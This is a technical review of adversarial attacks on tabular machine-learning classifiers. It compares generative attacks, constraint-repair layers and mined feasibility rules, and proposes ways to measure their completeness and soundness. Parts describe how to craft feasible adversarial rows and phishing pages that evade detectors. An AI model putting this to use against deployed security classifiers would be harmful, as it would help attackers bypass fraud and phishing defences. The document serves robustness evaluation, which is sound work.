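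The cutoff is also in doubt. The 95% point of the chi-square distribution is 15.5 for codes with 8 coordinates and 26.3 for codes with 16. The test should compare the squared distance with these numbers, or the distance with their square roots, 3.9 and 5.1. The printed formula instead compares the unsquared distance with 15.5 or 26.3. This allows squared distances of up to 240 or 692, so far fewer than one real row in a trillion would fail, rather than one in 20.

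The missing square root may be a misprint, since *TabAttackBench*, which has the same lead author, includes the root in a similar test. But there is some evidence that the looser cutoff was used. With the correct cutoff, about 25 of 500 unaltered rows should count as outliers, yet on electricity prices FGSM produced none among 500 altered rows for any of the three classifiers. Latent codes that do not follow a normal distribution could give the same result, so only the released code can show which cutoff was used.

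Neither cutoff easily explains why PGD on the code produced so many outliers (79% on the adult data), since it can move each of the 16 coordinates by only 0.5. VAEs often leave some coordinates unused, and the mean code barely varies along them. If the program computes its covariance matrix from these means, a shift of 0.5 along an unused coordinate counts as very large, even though the decoder ignores it and the row stays the same. PGD moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient, however small, whereas nothing in the attack by He and colleagues pushes an unused coordinate far. This may explain part of that attack's advantage over PGD on the code.

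### Flows, diffusion models and GANs

He et al. suggest that normalizing flows and diffusion models might improve on the VAE. A flow is exactly invertible, so it would have no reconstruction error, but it would need another way to handle categorical features.

With a diffusion model, a program could add some noise to an existing row and steer the noise removal towards a wrong prediction, similar to how diffusion models generate counterfactual explanations. The amount of noise sets a tradeoff similar to the VAE's. A little noise hardly changes the row, but adding a lot erases the information about which row the process started from.

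A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into rows, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. After enough training, the discriminator should no longer be able to tell the two apart. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so it offers no direct way to find the code of a given client. When He and colleagues tested how well a GAN and their VAE reproduce rows from the adult data, the GAN got only 11.6% of the categories right, compared with 98.6% for the VAE. This is a serious handicap for an attack that must stay close to an existing client, but it is only weak evidence of how realistic the GAN's new rows are, because a GAN isn't trained to reproduce particular rows.

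### Generators trained to attack

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, avoid the need for a code by giving the generator the original row as its input. The generator outputs an altered row, and its training minimises

the generator's usual loss − α · the classifier's loss + β · size of the change.

The first term keeps the rows realistic, the second rewards rows that the classifier gets wrong, and the third keeps each row near the original. VAE attacks and PGD run a new search for every row, whereas this method searches once, during training, and then needs one pass through the generator per row. This suits adversarial training, which needs many examples.

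They adapted three GANs (WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN) and one VAE for tables (TVAE), and attacked three neural networks on each of four datasets, which cover phishing addresses, intensive-care patients, home-equity credit and faults in steel plates. A row counts as a success only if it changes the prediction, lies within a distance budget and satisfies hand-written rules, such as one that an average transaction cannot exceed the largest. The paper gives the budget as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, a tenfold difference that matters for replication.

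Because tabular generators so often break such rules, Dyrmishi and colleagues added a repair layer that Stoian and others had designed for ordinary data generation. It takes rules in the form of linear inequalities,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≥ 0,

and an order in which to repair the features. If a row breaks a rule, the layer goes through the features in that order and moves each value just far enough to fit the rules and the values already settled.

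Suppose a generated row has an average transaction of 80 and a largest transaction of 60, which breaks the rule that the average cannot exceed the largest. If the average comes first in the order, the layer keeps it and raises the largest transaction to 80, but if the largest transaction comes first, the layer lowers the average to 60. Both repaired rows satisfy the rule, but the classifier's output may differ considerably between them. Dyrmishi and colleagues used a random order, so the repair may sometimes have undone an attack that another order would have preserved.

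Two inequalities can also express an exact sum. One requires total income to be at least salary plus bonus, and the other requires it to be at most that sum. If salary and bonus come first, the layer changes the impossible total of 60 to exactly 70.

Moving a value to the nearest permitted one takes simple arithmetic and has a gradient almost everywhere. The layer can therefore run during training, so the generator learns with the repair in place, or only afterwards on the finished rows. The table shows the success rates of WGAN, the best of the four generators, against a TabTransformer. "No attack" is the share of original rows that the classifier gets wrong.

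| Dataset | No attack | No repair | Repair afterwards | Repair in training | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 9% | 59% | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Intensive care | 22% | 4% | 22% | 18% | 64% |
| Home-equity credit | 28% | 33% | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| Steel plates | 35% | 25% | 45% | 54% | 74% |

Across all generators and classifiers, repairing rows after generation raised the success rate in all 36 settings outside the phishing data, but in only 2 of 12 on phishing. The layer changes only rows that break a rule, so the size of a gain gives a minimum for the share of invalid rows. Against another network, TorchRLN, repair raised WGAN's success on home-equity credit from 31% to 93%, so at least 62% of the generated rows must have broken a rule.

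Many of the other gains are weak evidence that the attacks work. An attack that returned every original row unchanged would score the "no attack" rate, because those rows satisfy the rules and the classifier already gets some of them wrong. CTGAN with repair scored 19% on intensive care against TorchRLN, the same as no attack. WGAN was the only generator that raised the error rate substantially, and it too failed on intensive care.

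The layer added at most 0.12 seconds when generating rows, but training took up to 4.7 times as long, in the worst case about 25 minutes instead of five. Even with repair, WGAN did worse than MoEvA2, the genetic search by Simonetto and colleagues, in every setting. WGAN came second on home-equity credit and steel plates, ahead of C-PGD and CAPGD. A trained generator alone is therefore a poor substitute for a slow search when measuring robustness, though it could quickly supply many training examples.

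### Feeding mined rules to a repair layer

The rules in these experiments came from people, but a repair layer does not depend on who wrote them. Some mined rules would fit directly. If a miner may compare two features of the same row, it can find

not (x.average > x.largest),

which is already a linear inequality. Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed only comparisons of a feature with itself in another row, so their settings could not have produced this rule.

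Most of their single-row rules are satisfied if any one of several conditions holds. For example, the income rule is "if salary is at least 45 and bonus at least 18, then total must be at least 63", so a row also satisfies it if the salary is below 45 or the bonus is below 18. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the layer to some if-then rules, and their extension might handle this one if it repairs the total last.

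Thousands of such rules would be much harder to satisfy. Raising the total to satisfy one rule may trigger another that requires a different change, and each rule with three alternatives can triple the number of combinations to consider. The NP-hardness proof by Asael and colleagues also applies to repair layers, so no known method can guarantee a valid row quickly for every set of mined rules. A tester could instead give the layer only the linear rules and leave the rest to a solver such as Z3, which would have to run separately for each row.

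A false mined rule would also do more damage inside a generator than in a final check. The layer forces every output to satisfy the rule, and if it operates during training, the training never rewards the generator for a row that breaks it. For example, the largest transaction in a small table might never exceed ten times the average, even though larger ones are possible. If this pattern were mined as a rule, the layer would shrink any larger transaction, and no attack through that generator could reach rows beyond the limit.

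## Measuring whether learned constraints are too loose or too strict

Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked one bank-marketing classifier under several sets of mined rules. Their attack had a feasible success rate of about 78% with a small, permissive set and about 30% with their standard set of 5,000 denial constraints. A tester who saw only one of these figures could call the classifier weak or fairly robust, depending on which figure they saw. To judge which is closer to the truth, the tester has to estimate whether each learned feasible set L is looser or stricter than the true set F, and by how much.

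### Upper and lower bounds

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), a framework for attacking neural networks, counts a row as feasible if the feature-extraction program could produce it from some raw data, such as a web page.

For any set of rows S, let V(S) be the share of test rows for which S contains an adversarial example within the budget. The tester wants to know V(F). Adding rows to S can only add adversarial examples, so if A is a sound set and B is a complete one,

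V(A) ≤ V(F) ≤ V(B).

Suppose a tester has 100 phishing pages, and genuine adversarial examples exist for 40 of them. A set of rows that is sound but too strict, because it leaves out some possible rows, might contain examples for only 25 pages. A set that is complete but too loose, because it also includes impossible rows, might contain examples for 60. By searching both sets exhaustively, the tester would learn that the true figure is between 25% and 60%.

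A weak search invalidates the upper bound but not the lower one. Every example that the search finds in A is genuine, so if it finds examples for only 15 pages, at least 15% are still vulnerable. But if it finds examples for 30 pages in B, 30% is not an upper bound, because the truth is 40%, or a lower bound, because some of the 30 examples may be impossible. A weak search can miss many examples in practice. On one phishing classifier, Ben-Tov and colleagues raised the success rate from 32.4% to 87.6% under the same clauses by changing only the attack.

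An exhaustive search is feasible for a small table, since ten yes/no features allow only 1,024 possible rows. For larger tables, a proof can sometimes replace the search. For example, Erdemir and colleagues' proof for 34.7% of spammers means that at most 65.3% were vulnerable to changes of that size, whatever F is.

If L is both too loose and too strict, even a perfect search gives no bound on the true rate. L might lack the only genuine examples for 15 of the 40 vulnerable pages and admit impossible examples for 5 of the other 60. The search would then report 30% instead of 40%, and a reader could not tell from the result alone that it was too low.

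### Accepting unseen rows

The simplest test of completeness is to hold out some real rows before mining and count how many L accepts. Even with the permissive clauses Sheatsley and colleagues chose, 401 unseen network connections (1.7%) and 14 unseen phishing pages (0.45%) violated at least one clause. Unless those records contain errors, L was not complete, and an attack restricted to L could not give a strict upper bound.

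The 14 pages broke 148 clauses between them, which fits the way the method spreads one relation over many clauses.

The standard set of 5,000 denial constraints was less complete. It accepted 95.4% of the real, unseen phishing pages, 88.3% of the bank clients and 84.7% of the census records. Small error rates add up across thousands of rules. For example, if 5,000 independent rules each failed for one client in 40,000, together they would reject about 12% of clients.

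Those rejections also affect the attack, because nearly 12% of the bank clients are outside L before the attack changes anything. To make such a client's row feasible, the solver has to change values that the attack may not have changed, and this can undo the misclassification.

Like Valiant's guarantee, this test gives little weight to rare rows that an attacker could choose. About three of the 1,500 bank clients in the test would be students who are married or over 35, so constraints that reject all of them would lower completeness by only 0.2 percentage points. A tester can partly correct for this by measuring completeness separately for rare categories, such as students or uncommon network protocols, if there are enough rows.

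### Drift in the data

Rules that were accurate when mined can become wrong as the world changes. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that network operators monitor the share of new traffic that breaks the rules. A single violation would mark a connection for inspection, and a rising violation rate would suggest that traffic patterns had changed.

Even a low violation rate of 1.7% would produce 17,000 alarms a day on a network with a million daily connections. A rise in the rate also has several possible causes, including new services, recording errors and an attack.

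More importantly, the alarm detects when L has become too strict but not when it has become too loose. The violation rate rises if a service starts using a new protocol, but not if it drops one. The operator has to learn about a dropped protocol some other way, for example from the service's documentation.

Neither group measured this effect over time. Ben-Tov and colleagues split their tables at random, so their training and test rows come from the same period. If the rows have dates, mining rules from the older ones and testing them on the newer ones would better show how the rules will perform later.

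### Breaking golden constraints on purpose

To test soundness, a tester needs impossible rows, and the table has none. Ben-Tov and colleagues make them with golden constraints, which are rules written by people:

1. Take an unseen real row that L accepts.
2. Choose a golden constraint.
3. Draw random new values that break it.
4. Check whether L now rejects the row.

Empirical soundness is the share of these altered rows that L rejects, over all rows and golden constraints. For example, the 34-year-old administrator with no earlier contacts might be given the outcome "success", and L should reject the altered row. Without step 1, L would get credit for rejecting an altered row whose original it had already rejected.

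They combine the two measures in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of completeness and soundness:

F1 = 2 · completeness · soundness / (completeness + soundness).

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of completeness and soundness, is low if either measure is low. A constraint set that accepts everything has 100% completeness and 0% soundness, so its F1 is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%.

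The table shows the results for the bank data. The second column counts the single-row rules obtained by replacing x′ in each denial constraint with a training row.

| Rule set | Single-row rules | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's clauses | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| 100 denial constraints, one fixed row each | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| 5,000 denial constraints, one fixed row each | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
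| 7,000 denial constraints, 500 fixed rows each | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% | 25.2% |

Valiant's clauses accepted almost every real client, but also 92% of the rows that broke a golden constraint. A hundred denial constraints did about as well as the 51,000 clauses. Binning may partly explain this, since clients with no contacts and clients with one may share a bin. At the other extreme, a set of 3.5 million rules rejected every altered row but also 86% of the real clients. Its perfect soundness score is therefore based on only the about 216 clients whose original rows it accepted.

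### Four rules are a small examination

The soundness score depends heavily on the golden constraints, and the bank data have only four. Two are nearly the same, since both link having no earlier contacts to an unknown outcome. The other two, on students' age and marital status and on administrators having secondary education, hold for typical clients but not for all possible ones. L's score therefore rises when it rejects a married student or an administrator with a university degree, although it should accept both. Up to half of the altered rows may be possible, so the test partly rewards excessive strictness.

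The average also does not show which rules L has learned. A score of 75.1% could mean that L catches about three-quarters of the violations of each rule, or that it catches every violation of three rules and almost none of the fourth. These two cases need different fixes, so a tester should report soundness separately for each golden constraint.

For the phishing data, Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote five golden constraints themselves. One caps the combined share of links to other sites and links that are empty or lead back to the same page at 100%. Only 99.9% of the pages comply, so either some links belong to both groups or the program that extracted the features made mistakes. The team reports no golden constraints for the census data, so the soundness of the rules used there is unknown.

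The test also lacks a control. Random new values can make a row unusual in ways unrelated to the golden constraint. If they change the administrator's row to describe an 80-year-old student, L might reject it because of a rule about age and balance. A tester could check this by changing the same features at random without breaking the golden constraint. If L rejects those rows nearly as often, the soundness score mostly reflects a tendency to reject unusual rows.

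### Random violations and chosen ones

An attacker searches for impossible rows that L accepts. If L rejects 99% of random impossible rows, an attack that tries 1,000 of them for one client will still find about ten that L accepts, and only one of those has to fool the classifier.

For example, when a client has salary 50 and bonus 20, the mined income rule rejects totals below 63 but accepts 65, although the correct total is 70. The rule would often reject random totals, which would make it look useful. But a solver that makes the smallest possible change to repair a row tends to stop just inside L, where the sum can still be wrong.

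The published figures suggest that the soundness score does not predict how L treats attack rows. L accepted 24.9% of the golden violations made from the 88.3% of clients it had accepted. If it treated attack rows the same way, at least 22% of them should satisfy the rules even if every one were impossible. Only 10.2% of the bank rows from TabPGD, the gradient search in CaFA, satisfied the rules before projection. TabPGD's successful rows differed from the originals in about six features, whereas breaking a golden constraint usually takes one or two changes, and more changes give L more chances to reject a row. After a successful projection, L accepts every repaired row by construction, so its rejection rate on random violations is of little use for estimating how many repaired rows are possible.

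A more direct test would count how many successful adversarial examples, after projection, break a golden constraint that the attack had not used. Ben-Tov and colleagues already had the rows and the golden constraints for two datasets, so this would have taken little extra work.

### Weighing the two errors

Ben-Tov and colleagues compare completeness to recall and soundness to precision, two standard measures of a classifier. The second comparison is inexact, because precision would be the share of accepted rows that are possible, whereas their soundness is the share of impossible test rows that L rejects.

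The difference is large when most candidates are impossible. Suppose an attack proposes 1,000 rows, of which only 100 are possible, and L has the error rates of the 5,000-rule set. L accepts about 88 of the 100 possible rows and 224 of the 900 impossible ones. About 72% of the accepted rows are then impossible, even though the 5,000-rule set has an F1 score of 81%.

F1 also gives both errors the same weight. For a security test, it may be worse to miss a real attack than to count an impossible one. A standard generalisation lets the tester choose:

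F_β = (1 + β²) · completeness · soundness / (β² · soundness + completeness).

With β = 2, completeness counts for more, and Valiant's clauses score 30% against 17% for the 3.5 million rules. F1 reverses this ranking, even though the 3.5 million rules reject 86% of real clients and Valiant's clauses reject fewer than 1%. The 5,000-rule set scores highest in both cases, at 81% and 85%, but the choice of β could change the winner among sets whose scores are closer together.

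Someone who wants to prove that a classifier is vulnerable has the opposite priority, so no single score suits both uses. Soundness matters most to them because one genuine adversarial example is more useful than many doubtful ones.

### Why stricter rules lower the success rate

In the bank experiment, feasible success fell from about 78% to about 30% as F1 rose from 13% to 80%. Ben-Tov and colleagues conclude that high-quality constraints make attacks harder, but F1 rose because they added rules, and adding rules shrinks L whether or not the rules are good. For example, requiring every client's age to be even would also reduce the success rate. The set of 3.5 million rules would presumably stop more attacks than the 5,000 rules do, even though its F1 is only 25%.

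The fall has at least three causes. The added rules exclude impossible rows, which corrects an overestimate of the danger. They also exclude possible rows, which causes an underestimate. Finally, they make the solver's task harder, so the attack misses more of the examples that L still contains.

The detailed results for TabPGD with projection show how much the third cause could matter. Under the 5,000 rules, the bank rows divided as follows:

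| After projection | Satisfied the rules | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the classifier | 28.4% | 26.0% |
| Did not fool it | 28.3% | 17.2% |

The 26.0% in the top right fooled the classifier, but the solver could not repair them within its limits. A better solver might have turned some of them into feasible successes, so 28.4% is a lower bound on the success rate under these rules. It would be a lower bound on the success rate for F only if the rows were possible.

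### Building the real object

The *FENCE* definition suggests that the most convincing test is to build something whose features match the altered row. Success shows that the row is possible, but failure is weaker evidence that it is impossible, because a more skilled tester might succeed.

Ben-Tov and colleagues converted up to about 55% of the adversarial examples for their 11 real phishing sites into pages that evaded detection. This figure is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability for this sample and classifier, and it doesn't depend on any mined rule.

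In this test, the mined rules did no better than limiting the number of features changed. In the larger experiment on phishing rows, projecting onto the rules had raised feasible success from 47.4% to 58.5%. The small study could easily have missed a gain of that size, or an equal loss, because 11 percentage points corresponds to only about one of its 11 pages. If the pages were a random sample, a success rate of six in 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

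The larger experiment measured feasibility with the same rules that the projection enforced, so projection was bound to look useful. A few dozen more hand-built pages would probably reveal more about the rules than thousands of extra rows scored by those rules.

### Judges that did not help with the attack

The same circularity affects the causal models in LCSA and the autoencoder of He and colleagues. The researchers used each model both to find rows and to test them, and a model is a poor test of rows chosen to satisfy it.

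As a more independent check, Zhou and colleagues also trained an isolation forest on the unaltered training data for each of their five datasets and counted how many successful adversarial examples it flagged as anomalies. The table lists the share flagged, then the share of altered rows that broke a hand-written rule in their separate test.

| Dataset | PGD | Autoencoder | CaFA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
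| Phishing | 70.2% / 32.4% | 48.1% / 38.2% | 32.7% / 23.6% | 19.4% / 4.1% |
| Loans | 58.1% / 58.5% | 59.4% / 45.6% | 21.3% / 52.1% | 10.3% / 22.6% |
| Botnet traffic | 98.3% / 72.1% | 79.8% / 75.4% | 73.7% / 63.2% | 52.9% / 51.5% |
| Intensive care | 90.4% / 45.6% | 92.7% / 42.9% | 63.2% / 42.3% | 33.7% / 13.1% |
| Malware | 75.4% / 25.2% | 55.3% / 32.8% | 39.7% / 22.1% | 23.2% / 7.5% |

The forest flagged between 48% and 93% of the autoencoder's examples, even though that attack is designed to produce rows that look like the data. In the tests by He and colleagues on phishing data with a multilayer perceptron, the autoencoder's success rate multiplied by the share of its rows that passed the outlier test was 80.6%, so at most 19.4% of the rows could have counted as outliers. The forest flagged 48.1% on what appears to be the same collection of 11,430 pages. The classifiers and budgets also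 differed, so the difference in outlier tests doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the attack's own test.

LCSA had the lowest rates throughout. Neither test used its causal models, so these results are better evidence that it produces realistic rows than its score under its own limit is. Its rate on botnet traffic was still above 50% in both tests, so its advantage over other attacks doesn't make its rows reliable.

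### Why a detector is an imperfect judge

The forest and the written rules often give different results. On the phishing data, the forest flagged fewer of the autoencoder's rows than of PGD's, but more of the autoencoder's rows broke a written rule. On the intensive-care data, the forest flagged 92.7% of the autoencoder's rows, while 42.9% broke a rule. Either the written rules miss many impossible rows or the forest flags many possible ones.

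The loan figures for CaFA point to the opposite error: the isolation forest flagged 21.3% of examples, while 52.1% broke a rule. That comparison is less certain, because the rule test used rows from before any projection and included unsuccessful attacks, while the forest was run only on successful examples. Still, isolation forests are known to be weak at detecting impossible combinations of ordinary values. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) also warns that the method may miss the subtle inconsistencies typical of sophisticated attacks.

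The forest's figures are hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues do not report how many unaltered rows it flags. If it flags 10% of real loan applications, LCSA's 10.3% means its rows look about as ordinary as real ones. If it flags only 1%, LCSA's rows are about ten times as likely as real ones to be flagged. Either is possible, depending on the threshold the user chooses. The ranking of the attacks is more informative than the percentages, though it could also change with the threshold.

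Itzhakev and colleagues propose comparing an altered row only with real rows from the class that the classifier predicts. A phishing page that the classifier labels legitimate may look normal among all web pages but unusual among legitimate ones, so a detector trained only on legitimate pages could flag it even if one trained on all pages missed it. They also check whether the features that drive the prediction are the ones that usually matter for that class.

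A class-specific detector may help a defender catch attacks, but it is a poor test of feasibility. A phishing page that fools the classifier is still a phishing page, so it should look unusual among legitimate ones. An unaltered phishing page that the classifier misses could also fail the test, even though it is a real page.

Even a detector that played no part in the attack is usually trained on the same table as L. If the table has no DNS traffic over TCP, the mined clauses may exclude such traffic, and an isolation forest may also flag it as anomalous. Their agreement then reflects the same gap in the data. A source outside the table, such as a protocol specification, a second dataset or a working object, can expose a shared error.

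### Reporting results over a range of strictness

Some tools reduce all of this to one number. AURORA, the testing tool by Silva and colleagues, gives less weight to altered rows that seem implausible and merges the results into a single robustness score. A row gets full weight if its distance from the original is below a threshold

T = 2C + the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features,

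where C is the number of categorical features. Beyond T, the weight falls steadily and reaches 10% at a distance of 2T. Changing one category counts as a distance of 2, because one entry of the encoding switches off and another switches on.

This weighting catches large changes but not small impossible ones. The version of the bank table used by Ben-Tov and colleagues has four categorical features, so T is at least 8. Changing the outcome from "unknown" to "success" for a client with no earlier contacts has a distance of only 2, so AURORA would give the impossible row full weight. Readers also can't tell from the final score whether a classifier did well because it resisted the attacks or because AURORA discounted them. AURORA reports both an average over all attacks and a worst case based on the most effective attack for each objective. The worst case is useful when some attacks are weak.

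Zhou and colleagues set a better example for reporting. They ran LCSA at five levels of structural strictness and five limits on total change, and published all 25 results for each dataset. On botnet traffic, the share of rows the classifier still got right ranged from 58.0% in the loosest setting to 94.5% in the strictest. With the largest permitted change, tightening the structural limit alone raised that share only from 58.0% to 64.5%, so most of the range came from the size of the change. Publishing every result also makes mistakes easier to spot. For example, the phishing result in the strictest setting is 25.4% in the main text but 62.1% in the chart.

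A tester who mines rules could do something similar:

1. Before mining, set aside real rows, preferably the most recent ones, and ask people who know the domain to write golden constraints without seeing the mined rules.
2. Rank the mined rules and build nested sets from them, such as the top 100, the top 1,000 and the top 5,000, with the same fixed rows throughout.
3. For each set, report completeness, including for rare categories, and soundness for each golden constraint.
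4. Run several attacks under each set and count a row as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. Also report how many unaltered rows the classifier already gets wrong.
5. Check the successful rows with the golden constraints and with a detector, and run the same detector on unaltered rows for comparison.
6. Try to build a random sample of the successful rows as real objects, or ask an expert whether they could exist.

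Because the sets are nested, any adversarial example that satisfies the top 5,000 rules also satisfies the top 100, so the tester can reuse it for the looser set without further search. If an attack finds more examples under the stricter rules than under the looser ones, it must have missed some under the looser rules. The tester can detect this without knowing anything about F.

For the bank classifier, such a report would give a success rate of about 78% under the permissive rules and about 30% under the 5,000-rule set. It would add that the permissive rules miss most golden violations, that the stricter rules reject nearly 12% of real clients, and that neither success rate is a guaranteed bound. If the same attacks succeeded less often against a second classifier at every level of strictness, the tester would have some reason to prefer it despite not knowing F. If the classifiers' ranking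 changed between levels, the tester would next examine the rules that caused the change, because the choice between the classifiers would depend on whether those rules are true.
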